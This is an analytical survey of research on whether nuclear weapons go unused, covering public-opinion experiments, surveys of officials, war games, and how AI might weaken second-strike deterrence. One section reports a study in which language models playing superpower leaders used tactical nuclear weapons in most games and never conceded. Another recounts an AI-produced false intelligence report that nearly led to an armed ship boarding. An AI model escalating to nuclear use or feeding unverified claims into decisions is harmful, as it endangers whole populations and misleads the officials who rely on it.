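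Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco studied Russian attitudes to a nuclear strike on NATO for *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud*. After the invasion, they ran a new experiment on a representative sample of Russians. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that overall approval had not changed significantly, although Russian commentators had by then been calling for nuclear strikes for some time. Smetana and Onderco think Russians had become more used to the idea of nuclear use but also more worried about NATO's retaliation, and that these two changes cancelled out.

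If that is right, fear partly replaced moral aversion as a reason to disapprove of nuclear use. But the researchers measured these worries rather than assigning them at random, so the explanation is less secure than the finding that approval was stable. One of their comparisons also fits the explanation poorly. They varied whether the hypothetical conflict was over Crimea, against Ukraine, or over the Baltic states, which belong to NATO, and respondents disapproved of nuclear use about equally in both cases. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so a public restrained mainly by fear of retaliation should have been more permissive in the Crimean case. Perhaps Russians expected NATO to respond in either conflict, as American officials had warned in 2022. People in a country at war may also be careful about what they tell a pollster.

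### When it cannot

This line of research began with a scenario in which the opponent could not retaliate. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked a national sample of Americans about a hypothetical laboratory in Syria where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon. The United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles. Both strikes would kill about the same number of civilians, but the researchers varied how likely the conventional one was to succeed. Only about 19 per cent preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to succeed, compared with just over half when the conventional strike was half as likely to succeed as the nuclear one.

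The first figure shows that most people would rather not use a nuclear weapon if another weapon works as well, and the second shows how quickly they abandon that preference. Press and his colleagues call this a weak aversion and found few signs that people considered nuclear use unthinkable. Those who opposed it mainly feared setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Sagan gives the same explanation for restraint in wars such as Vietnam. Their answers suggest that many people were thinking about a later attack on their own side, even though the scenario included no retaliation.

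Holding the number of deaths equal also removes part of what makes nuclear weapons objectionable, because someone who opposes them for killing whole cities has less reason to object when one kills no more people than a conventional missile would. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether Americans reject nuclear weapons as such, but a weaker test of whether they would reject a typical nuclear attack.

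*When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz 2024) varied which country used a nuclear weapon. People should have been more tolerant of a strike by an ally if they objected mainly to being responsible for one themselves, and less tolerant if they held their own government to a lower standard. Support was neither higher nor lower when an ally or partner carried out the attack, and it ranged between 37 and 54 per cent. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, and support might have been lower if they had, according to Lawfare's account of the research.

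The most detailed recent study is *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in June 2026. It uses a scenario that Sagan and Valentino designed to resemble President Truman's choice in 1945. Iran attacks the United States, and the Americans will win the ground war that follows, but with heavy losses. Dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city would end the war sooner. In the autumn of 2024, the researchers gave versions of this scenario to 2,957 American adults. The projected deaths of American troops ranged from 100 to 40,000, and one version didn't mention them. The bomb would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. In every version, Iran couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons and the United States was certain to win.

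People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to use them as projected American losses rose. This is what we would expect if they were weighing costs and benefits, and it counts against a taboo in the strict sense. But there was significant support for the larger bomb even when it would kill 20,000 Iranian civilians for each of only 100 American soldiers saved, which is difficult to describe as careful weighing.

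Two other results are harder to reconcile with deterrence theory's assumption that leaders are rational. In the first, the bomb saved 8,000 American lives in both versions compared, but support for using it was higher when it cut losses from 8,000 to zero than from 20,000 to 12,000. The researchers had predicted this from prospect theory, a psychological theory in which each further loss feels smaller than the last. If, for illustration, people felt deaths in proportion to the square root of their number, going from 8,000 deaths to none would bring about 89 units of relief, and going from 20,000 to 12,000 only about 32.

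The second result came from offering people all three options together, after they had chosen between the ground war and one of the bombs. A strike that killed 100,000 civilians could now look like the lesser evil, because the alternatives included one that killed 2 million. Adding an option that a person would never choose shouldn't change how they rank the other two. Military planners draw up the options presented in the White House, so the way they arrange them could make nuclear use more likely even if the enemy's ability to hit back stayed the same.

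I doubt that these biases do much to weaken deterrence of a full nuclear war between mutually vulnerable rivals. The losses would so far exceed any gain that a leader could misjudge both badly and still see that attacking was a mistake. People's declining sensitivity to larger losses may even help explain why small arsenals deter. Under the square-root assumption, losing ten cities would feel only about three times as bad as losing one, and Bundy thought that losing one was already too much. The biases are more worrying for a single low-yield strike, where the gain and the expected loss may be so close that a little persuasion could change the decision.

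Support for using the bomb also rose with a person's score on a scale of punitive attitudes, which asked about the death penalty, Hell and whether some people deserve to suffer. Sixty-eight per cent of Republicans scored high, compared with 8 per cent of Democrats. The basic argument for deterrence considers a wish to punish only in the victim of an attack, but here it appears in people deciding whether to strike first.

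However, a UMass Amherst survey found that 83 per cent of Americans, and the same share of those with military training, think another nuclear strike on a civilian area should never be legal. This is hard to reconcile with half the public approving of a nuclear strike on North Korea, unless many people hold a principle but set it aside when a scenario gives them a reason to. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery found that reminding people of the legal and ethical rules against attacking civilians lowered support for bombing an Iranian city. The public's moral objection seems to be real, but people don't always have it in mind. Government lawyers might remind a president of it, but it is also possible that nobody would.

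### Officials and members of parliament

Members of the public don't decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, so some researchers have surveyed people closer to the decision. Between October 2024 and January 2025, one team questioned 103 members of the British parliament and 420 American and 406 British government employees. Participants took the role of national security adviser to their president or prime minister. In the scenario, Iran had killed about 4,700 of their country's troops in a chemical attack, despite an explicit warning that this would bring a nuclear response. Participants could recommend a large conventional strike with a moderate chance of destroying Iran's chemical stockpile, or a small nuclear strike with a high chance.

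The researchers varied only the result of an opinion poll, in which 81 per cent of the public supported nuclear retaliation in one version and opposed it in the other.

| Participants | Would advise a nuclear strike, public opposed | Would advise it, public in favour | Expected their leader to prefer it, public opposed | Expected it, public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% | 48% | 67% |
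| British government employees | 26% | 42% | 37% | 59% |
| British members of parliament | 19% | 35% | 23% | 36% |

The 16-point difference among members of parliament fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, probably because the sample was so small. The effect was clear in the two larger samples.

These figures give some experimental support to the idea that a leader can be restrained by a norm he doesn't share, as Nixon apparently was over Vietnam. In both versions, Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons and the moral facts were the same. Only other people's opinion differed, and it shifted the advice by as much as 23 points. The shift went in both directions, though, and a public that wanted revenge made nuclear use more likely. Public opinion therefore protects non-use only while the public opposes using the weapons.

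In a second scenario, two North Korean nuclear missiles hit an American or British naval group and the South Korean port of Busan, killing more than 40,000 people. Participants were more willing to recommend a nuclear strike on North Korea than on Iran, and the poll had less effect in the North Korean scenario. The two scenarios differ in too many ways for this comparison to be a fair test of deterrence. North Korea could fire again and Iran could not, which should have made participants more reluctant to strike North Korea if deterrence was at work. But North Korea had already broken the taboo and killed far more people, and a strike might have destroyed the rest of its weapons before it used them.

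The result better supports the threat of nuclear retaliation on which deterrence depends, since many of these participants were ready to recommend carrying it out. In a third scenario, in which Pakistan had used four small nuclear weapons on Indian forces, most participants in every group thought that India's prime minister would probably prefer nuclear retaliation, even when the Indian public opposed it. Among the Americans, the share was 61 per cent when the public was opposed and 82 per cent when it was in favour. If observers in a rival capital think the same way, they can fear retaliation without understanding why it would be rational.

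Few of the participants had any experience with nuclear decisions. The government employees held some kind of policy job and answered through a commercial survey website. They answered alone, in a few minutes, and chose between two options the survey gave them.

### People playing against each other

War games come closer to a real crisis because participants argue with colleagues, face opponents who respond, and deal with the results of their earlier moves. Goddard and Larkin include two war-game studies in the recent wave of research on non-use, one by Reid Pauly (2018) and one by Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum (2023).

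During the Cold War, the Pentagon regularly brought together senior officers, diplomats and officials to play out crises over several days. Pauly read the declassified records of 26 of these games to see how often the American players used nuclear weapons and what they said about it. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, whether or not their opponents had them.

War games with officials are about as close as research has come to observing the relevant people decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Half of the public endorses a nuclear strike in surveys when it would bring a military advantage, while officials who spent days on the problem mostly would not order one. One explanation is that officials know more about what could go wrong. Another is that researchers fix the results of a strike in a survey, including the number of deaths and the chance of success. In a game, as in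 life, players have to guess what the other side will do next, and that uncertainty is itself a reason for caution. The British and American employees, who are officials but answered a survey, fall somewhere in between, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

Pauly's games are less helpful for separating fear from conscience because the players held back against both kinds of opponent, as the United States did in real wars. The games also lack controls, since nobody assigned the scenarios at random and no two games differed in only one respect.

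Reddie and Goldblum's approach supplies those controls. They built an online game in which players run rival countries, some with nuclear weapons, and the researchers set each country's arsenal. They can run many games with the same map and rules, give players low-yield nuclear weapons in only some of them, and see whether their choices change. This addresses one of the oldest disagreements in deterrence theory, over whether smaller weapons make nuclear use more tempting or the threat of it more believable. Goddard and Larkin describe the recent research as focused more on new methods than on new theories, which fits these games. The games' weakness is that players can quickly start again even after destroying the world in the game.

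That objection applies to all war games, including Pauly's. No player loses a family or a country. If fear of death restrains leaders, a game will understate that restraint, since it removes most of the fear. But a general in a Pentagon game had colleagues watching, some of whom might later decide on his promotion, so he may have played more or less cautiously than he would have acted in a real crisis. The first bias is reassuring for the claim that retaliation is enough to deter, because officials were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when nobody was going to die.

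### Language models playing against each other

In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London replaced the human players with large language models, AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The scenarios included a challenge to an alliance, a contest over resources and a fear that the other side was about to strike first.

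Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones for use against military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. That is 20 of the 21. In the remaining game two copies of GPT-5.2 manoeuvred for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. The models differed a good deal in how far they went. Counting a game against a copy as two appearances, each model appeared 14 times:

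| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike or higher | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In Payne's war games with AI models, nuclear threats rarely worked. The opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear-level action, and 18 per cent after tactical use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, whereas in Powell's models of brinkmanship the side with less resolve does best to give way early. Payne also found little evidence of a nuclear taboo. The AI models treated tactical nuclear use as a step in a negotiation and set their limit much higher, at the destruction of whole societies.

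GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it avoided escalation and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it always used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further, and it won three-quarters of them. A human leader might do something similar, because by the earlier formula, a leader who faces certain defeat will accept a much higher risk of all-out war than one who can wait.

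Critics have found several problems with the 95 per cent figure. King's College London, Payne's own university, describes it as the share of games in which models *threatened* nuclear strikes, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) says that nuclear weapons "were used". The confusion arises because Payne counts every action at or above a certain rung of the ladder as nuclear use, although some of the higher rungs are only threats. A model that threatened a strategic strike without firing anything would therefore still count as having used nuclear weapons.

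The game also included accidents. Once a side took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace its choice with one up to three rungs higher. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a detailed critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that they could only escalate the conflict. The totals for each model include these accidents. Two of the three instances of all-out war in the table were accidents, which occurred after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

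According to the same critique, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or something more severe in at most 11 per cent of its actions. Both figures can be right, because the games averaged about 31 actions, counting both sides. If each action had an independent 8 per cent chance of being nuclear, 92 per cent of games would contain at least one nuclear action. The critic is right that the models were not constantly choosing nuclear use, but the figure per game is more relevant here because a single nuclear attack would end the record of non-use.

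The scoring seems to me a bigger problem. According to *AI Goes Nuclear* (2026), a senior researcher at RAND questioned whether the design encouraged escalation. Every game produced a winner, mostly by a knockout, even when it reached all-out nuclear war. Nuclear revolution theory starts from the premise that nobody can win such a war. A player that ignored mutual destruction may just have been playing by rules that still allowed it to win, so the result does little to refute the theory. Running the games again with a rule that both sides lose if their cities are destroyed would be more informative.

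It is unclear whether the models' choices are evidence of how governments would act. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no political leader would hand over the most important decision of his life to a machine, or follow its advice against his own judgement. It adds that nobody has data on fighting a nuclear war for a model to learn from. Payne agrees that no one is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions, and presents the games as a way to study crises once researchers know how the models differ from people. They do seem to differ in work Payne cites by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave the same crisis between the United States and China to language models and to national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive, and small changes in the wording had a large effect on them.

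The results also cover only three models, which their makers have since replaced with much more capable ones. GPT-5.2's behavior changed markedly under a deadline, so even the same model may not behave the same way in a slightly different game.

On the surface, the models resemble the American public in the surveys more than the officials in Pauly's games, because they were ready to use a small nuclear weapon when doing so offered an advantage. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt in 1962, and may not have inherited the horror that people feel at pictures of Hiroshima. If so, replacing people with models removes both restraints, and the games can't show which one keeps human leaders from using nuclear weapons.

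## Whether AI could take away a rival's ability to retaliate

AI could affect nuclear restraint far more by changing what each side can destroy than by advising its leaders. If American and Chinese nuclear forces can still retaliate once AI is much more advanced, even a long lead in AI will not let one country dictate terms to the other. If the country that is behind can no longer retaliate, the leading country will have much less to fear from a war, and the main restraint between the two will weaken.

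Whether AI could take away a rival's ability to retaliate also affects how hard it makes sense to race. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of intellectual work. Supporters of a race to AGI often assume that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner could dominate the losers and argue that racing would itself make nuclear relations less stable.

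Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, treat nuclear deterrence as central to the AI competition for the same reason. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Winter-Levy said that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, but can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. An AI boom that made the United States even richer would not obviously change that.

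In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) expect that a country that lost the AI race but kept its nuclear forces could protect its own territory and not much else. The winner could still fight proxy wars with better weapons, and the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If AI let the winner disarm its rivals, the winner could demand tribute or annex territory. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which of these futures is more likely.

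An attacker can escape retaliation by destroying the other side's weapons, blocking the order to fire them, or shooting down the missiles it fires. AI might help with each, and might also make the necessary equipment much cheaper.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Winter-Levy thinks AI would most plausibly expose submarines by extending what navies already do. Software would combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites whose radar can sometimes detect a submarine's wake, and it would filter out noise that human analysts cannot. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, adds that large numbers of underwater drones could follow a submarine once another sensor had found it.

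Rough arithmetic shows why better filtering would matter. If 30 million square miles of ocean were divided into squares one mile across, a detector that wrongly reported a submarine in only one square per million would still produce about thirty false contacts in each search of the whole area, probably more than the number of real submarines there. AI could reduce that number a great deal, but the other side can cheaply raise it again by jamming sensors or by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. The attacker then has to use weapons on every contact or risk ignoring a real submarine.

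Russia and China also keep their missile submarines fairly close to home, where they can use the same new sensors to protect the submarines. If submarines ever did become easy to find in the open ocean, a country could move them to a large lake, out of reach of enemy navies. A colleague of Fearon's has suggested Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Submarines will probably remain hard to find for a long time. Stefanick, whose work Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years. China has the smallest margin of safety because its present submarines are noisy.

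The searcher has a better chance on land. Satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals already supply more data on mobile launchers than analysts can examine, and China has helpfully driven its launchers through Beijing in parades, so there are plenty of pictures to train software on. Faster analysis also shrinks the area an attacker has to bomb. On open ground, a launcher that moves at speed *v* could be anywhere within an area of

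π*v*²*t*²

after a time *t*. At 60 kilometres an hour, that is about 2,800 square kilometres half an hour after the last sighting, but only about 80 after five minutes. Cutting the delay to a sixth cuts the area to a thirty-sixth.

The same formula helps the hider, since driving twice as fast makes the area four times as large. Lalwani lists other simple countermeasures, including decoys, netting over roads and moving at night or under cloud. In a crisis, a country could also attack the satellites. Fearon adds that a crew can choose its route by tossing a coin in private. No computer can predict the result, so the attacker would have to see the launcher rather than predict where it would be.

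Most of these measures are cheap and require no advanced AI, so the hider probably keeps the advantage here too. The hider has to know when to use them, though. China would notice if the United States launched many new satellites or laid millions of sensors in the Pacific, but Winter-Levy warns that it might not notice if American computers became much better at interpreting data they already had. Of the ways AI could threaten a second strike, this is the most likely to surprise the other side.

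### Disrupting command systems

A country can't retaliate with its surviving weapons if the order to fire never reaches them. An attacker with very capable AI might break into a rival's networks, blind its early-warning systems or delay its orders. Pimpale thinks outright hacking of warning systems is unlikely, but that AI could confuse them or make officers trust them less. Pimpale also points to how good Anthropic's Mythos model is at finding software flaws.

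The defences are extensive. According to Lalwani, the American command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries' bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Goldstein and Salib point out that the weapons themselves are simple by modern standards and not connected to any network. Fearon proposes isolating the command systems more strictly from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes. A country may also retaliate even if its leaders are killed. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

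An attacker also can't test its malware on the real target, because the attempt might look like the start of a war. It would have to rely on a model of a network that the other side keeps secret. Any damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the network recovered. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay that otherwise makes strong claims about what AI could do, argues that an attack on command systems would most realistically give the attacker a few minutes or hours.

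Winter-Levy considers this the hardest area to assess, because AI will help people fix software flaws as well as exploit them. A country determined to retaliate can probably make sure that it will, but some of the methods are dangerous. Goldstein and Salib expect a frightened government to let lower-ranking officers launch weapons, or to build a system that fires automatically unless someone regularly cancels the launch. Either step would make the country harder to disarm and more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake.

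AI-assisted hacking could also discourage attacks. Fearon notes that a commander who suspects the enemy has hacked his systems has less reason to trust a complicated plan, and if both sides have this doubt, both should be more reluctant to attack.

### Missile defence and the cost of an interceptor

Better software could predict a missile's path sooner and tell warheads from decoys, and AI might help engineers design lighter, cheaper interceptors. The other side can respond by adding warheads and decoys, or by using missiles that manoeuvre in flight. It can also disguise its missile tests to mislead AI systems trained on them. If missiles could no longer get through at all, a country could deliver nuclear weapons by sea, and Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. A full Russian or Chinese arsenal should easily overwhelm missile defences. Defence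 has a better chance against the few missiles left after a first strike, and the argument about AI is largely about how cheaply an attacker could build a defence that stops them.

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks nuclear deterrence has lasted because escaping it costs too much, not because escape is physically impossible. He uses a Cold War measure, the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of one more weapon with the price of neutralising it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A country that adds 100 missiles for $100 million forces its rival to spend $1 billion, so the rival gives up. If AI lowers the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, stopping those 100 missiles costs only $10 million, and the country building missiles can't keep up.

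He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s, but the interceptor in the example becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold cut would bring its cost to $1 million, the same as the missile's, which would remove the missile builder's cost advantage without giving the defence one.

Even a tenfold cut would be difficult, judging by the accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale cites, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development take up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales and administration 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent pays for making products and operating launches. If AI did all the research, sales and administration for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. Pimpale answers that intellectual work also accounts for much of the price of components. A star tracker, which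 a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. Military products carry extra costs for paperwork and security clearances. Such savings make a tenfold cut conceivable. A hundredfold cut would probably also need mass production or much better robots, neither of which his forecast relies on.

The example also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. Glaser and Fetter assumed that each interceptor has a 30 per cent chance of success, and at that rate a defender needs nine for a 96 per cent chance of stopping one warhead. Decoys raise the number further, and so does putting the interceptors in orbit, where few are in range at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors.

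| Price of an interceptor | Interceptors needed per added missile | Cost of stopping a $1 million missile |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | $10 million |
| $1 million | 1 | $1 million |
| $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 |
| $100,000 | 9, at 30 per cent success each | $900,000 |
| $100,000 | 99, with ten decoys that look like the warhead | $9.9 million |
| $100,000 | 1,600, in orbit | $160 million |

If each warhead comes with ten good decoys, the defence has to fire at the decoys too, which cancels almost all the savings from the cheap interceptor. Once the defence identifies a decoy, it can ignore it at no cost. AI that could pick out the real warhead would therefore be worth more than AI that made interceptors cheaper.

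Cheap interceptors would still matter after a successful first strike. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of them in orbit. At $100,000 each, 30,000 would cost $3 billion before launch and replacement costs, which a superpower could easily afford. By the estimate above, they could stop about nineteen missiles fired together from one area. They would fail against a few hundred missiles, or against fewer that climbed faster than the Hwasong-18. Pimpale's argument therefore depends on the same technology also exposing submarines and launchers to a first strike, so that few missiles are left to intercept.

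It depends even more on the gap between the two countries. The ratio changes only because the leader's costs fall while its rival's stay the same. If AI made American interceptors and Chinese missiles both ten times cheaper, the ratio would still be ten to one in China's favour. China has a large AI industry of its own, so cheaper production is a more serious threat to countries without one. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly predicts that China will keep its deterrent even if the United States reaches AGI first, but that Russia, which has almost no ability to compete in AI, will eventually lose the means to maintain a credible one. Smaller nuclear powers are even more vulnerable.

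### How sure an attacker could be

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon complains that arguments about AI and nuclear weapons often become "Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. Whenever someone proposes a countermeasure, someone else can imagine an AI that defeats it. If the command system is isolated from the internet, for example, the imagined AI brainwashes its operators. Fearon accepts that he has no answer to an AI with that power, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be anyone's main problem if it existed. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do, such as break the laws of physics, predict a coin toss without the necessary information, or turn a brilliant design into thousands of working machines without factories and time.

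His main argument is about complexity. A disarming strike requires thousands of things to go right at almost the same moment, from sensors and communications to the missiles themselves. Suppose there are 1,000 essential steps and each works independently with a probability of 99.9 per cent. The chance that they all work is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To raise that to 99 per cent, each step would have to work 99.999 per cent of the time. A real plan would have backup systems so that it did not depend on every step, but backups can fail too, and some faults affect many systems at once.

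The attacker also has no good way to find out how likely the attack is to fail. Airlines know how reliable their planes are because they have flown them millions of times. To be 95 per cent confident that an attack had less than a 1 per cent chance of failing, an attacker would need about 300 successful full rehearsals in a row, and nobody can hold even one against a real opponent. Simulations would help only as far as their assumptions were right. Fearon concedes that AI could make the simulations much better, but leaders would struggle to tell whether they were more accurate or just more convincing.

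Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Fearon's summary, Geist argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be computationally intractable, meaning no possible computer could do it in a useful time. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. A problem that is intractable in general can still be easy in most of the cases that come up, and AI has become very good at problems that once looked hopeless. But a country hiding its weapons can try to place its decoys so that the cases that come up are hard.

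That is why Geist's other argument, about deception, is more convincing. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his view that AI could become a "fog of war machine". The hider can use AI to work out which false signals will fool the searcher's AI. The hider only has to leave the searcher in doubt, because the searcher must be right about every weapon.

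Lalwani describes this doubt from the perspective of a president who is told that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it. If he did, he would still have to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief, and live with the political and moral consequences if the attack worked. Winter-Levy cites the United States' restraint when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, but that example is only partly reassuring because it had few bombs in those years.

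An imperfect attack might still attract supporters of damage limitation, who see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Suppose AI let the United States destroy 295 of 300 Chinese missiles. The retaliation would be much smaller, but it would also be almost certain. If a successful attack is a gain of 1 and full retaliation is a loss of 100, cutting the damage to a tenth raises the chance of retaliation that an attacker can accept from about 1 per cent to 9 per cent. With five missiles left, the real chance would be far higher. In calm conditions, then, even a huge improvement in American capabilities would not make attacking worthwhile unless the United States could also stop the few remaining missiles. Pimpale has in mind this combination of destroying most of the missiles and stopping the rest.

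AI could also change how much damage a government is willing to accept. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* pointed out that a country run largely by machines could restore them from backups after a nuclear war. Its author replied that democratic governments would keep caring about their citizens, but that other governments might be tempted to care less once automation meant they no longer needed people to run the economy. The basic argument for deterrence assumes that leaders want their society to survive, and that assumption might weaken even if every missile stayed hidden.

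### The report about a Chinese ship

People can act quickly on an AI system's mistake. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen 2026, CNN) describes a false report, produced using AI, that circulated through the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called the operation off.

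According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), which summarizes CNN's reporting, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result in the standard format for intelligence reports, which seems to have made it look like any other report. CNN found that different parts of the military use different AI systems and have no common standard for checking their output.

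The story rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the "entirely false" report had "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration. Boarding a merchant ship would have angered China, but much more would have had to happen before fighting broke out. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say where the ship was going.

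The case partly supports and partly undermines Lalwani's point about certainty. Officials did eventually doubt the report, and anyone proposing a nuclear attack based on an AI system's findings would face far more questions. But they doubted it only after the aircraft had taken off, and a report that seems to have gone through the usual channels gets less scrutiny than an AI system's claim to the president that its findings are certain. The officials also had time to check, since a cargo ship is slow. Early-warning officers would have minutes, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that AI is becoming ever more closely integrated with nuclear command systems.

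### Periods of weakness

Nearly every countermeasure, and nearly every way of defeating one, takes time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore think the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast the threatened country adapts. If AI goes from below human ability to far above it within months, which they call a fast takeoff, a country could be vulnerable until its countermeasures were ready. They consider this possible enough for governments to plan for.

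Past technology arrived more slowly, so the United States and the Soviet Union had years to adjust to each improvement. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a hypothetical in which the United States instead acquired a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. The United States would have been tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify their forces, and the Soviets might have been tempted to act first.

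A fast takeoff would speed up the design of weapons more than their deployment. An AI system might design a better interceptor in a day, but people would still have to build it, put it into orbit and learn how to use it. Even the Trump administration's optimistic schedule for Golden Dome allows about three years, and armed forces usually take much longer than that to test new equipment and change their plans. The exception is software that extracts more from existing data, which could improve almost overnight. A short period of vulnerability is therefore more plausible for China's mobile launchers than for its whole arsenal, but an attacker would have to disable the whole arsenal to prevent retaliation.

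If Pimpale's forecast for the mid-2030s is right, China has about a decade to prepare. China added roughly 100 warheads in a single recent year, and could add decoys faster. But if the United States could build countermeasures more cheaply than China could build weapons, those years would help the United States more, and each Chinese addition would only postpone the problem. Pimpale sees a treaty limiting interceptors, satellites or military computing as one way to avoid this, although the leading country would have little reason to sign it.

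### Getting round a deterrent that still works

A country with a large lead might also leave its rival's nuclear weapons alone and make demands too small to be worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States builds up overwhelming conventional strength around Taiwan and uses AI-assisted persuasion to convince the Chinese elite that a war there would end in humiliation. Deniable attacks on Chinese industry could widen the lead. No single step would justify nuclear retaliation, but after enough of them China would have lost what its deterrent was meant to protect.

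This strategy exploits the fact that nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are high. But nobody knows which demand will be the last one a rival tolerates, and leaders sometimes put up with a great deal and then react violently to something minor. Winter-Levy notes that economic sanctions, propaganda and cyberattacks have a poor record of coercing nuclear-armed states. AI might improve that record, but the target's leaders could use their own AI advisers to see through the persuasion. The strategy seems more likely to win concessions on a rival's less important interests than to make it surrender.

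### What belief alone could do

Even if Fearon is right that no AI will ever be able to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, governments could believe otherwise. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, in other chapters of the Kreps and colleagues volume, warn that a state might attack because it believed, rightly or wrongly, that its rival was about to become safe from retaliation. Pimpale expects the belief to affect policy before anyone has built the satellites and interceptors in his forecast. He expects governments to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning.

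If a rival seems able to find all of a country's nuclear weapons, an obvious response is to launch on warning, which means firing before the rival's missiles land. But this leaves little time to check for a false alarm. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China, and Pimpale notes that one fired on a low path from a nearby submarine could arrive in about ten minutes.

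Suppose that the United States and China each adopted a posture with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of starting a nuclear war by mistake. The combined risk would be about 2 per cent every decade. That might be worth accepting if AI had created a larger risk of a disarming attack, but otherwise both countries would be less safe. Other countermeasures also add risks. Launchers that drive faster crash more often, and a submarine that communicates less to avoid detection is harder to recall.

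Fearon thinks a planned attack out of the blue is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Exaggerated claims about AI can add to that danger. They can make one government more confident that its strike would work, and make the other more likely to seem about to fire.

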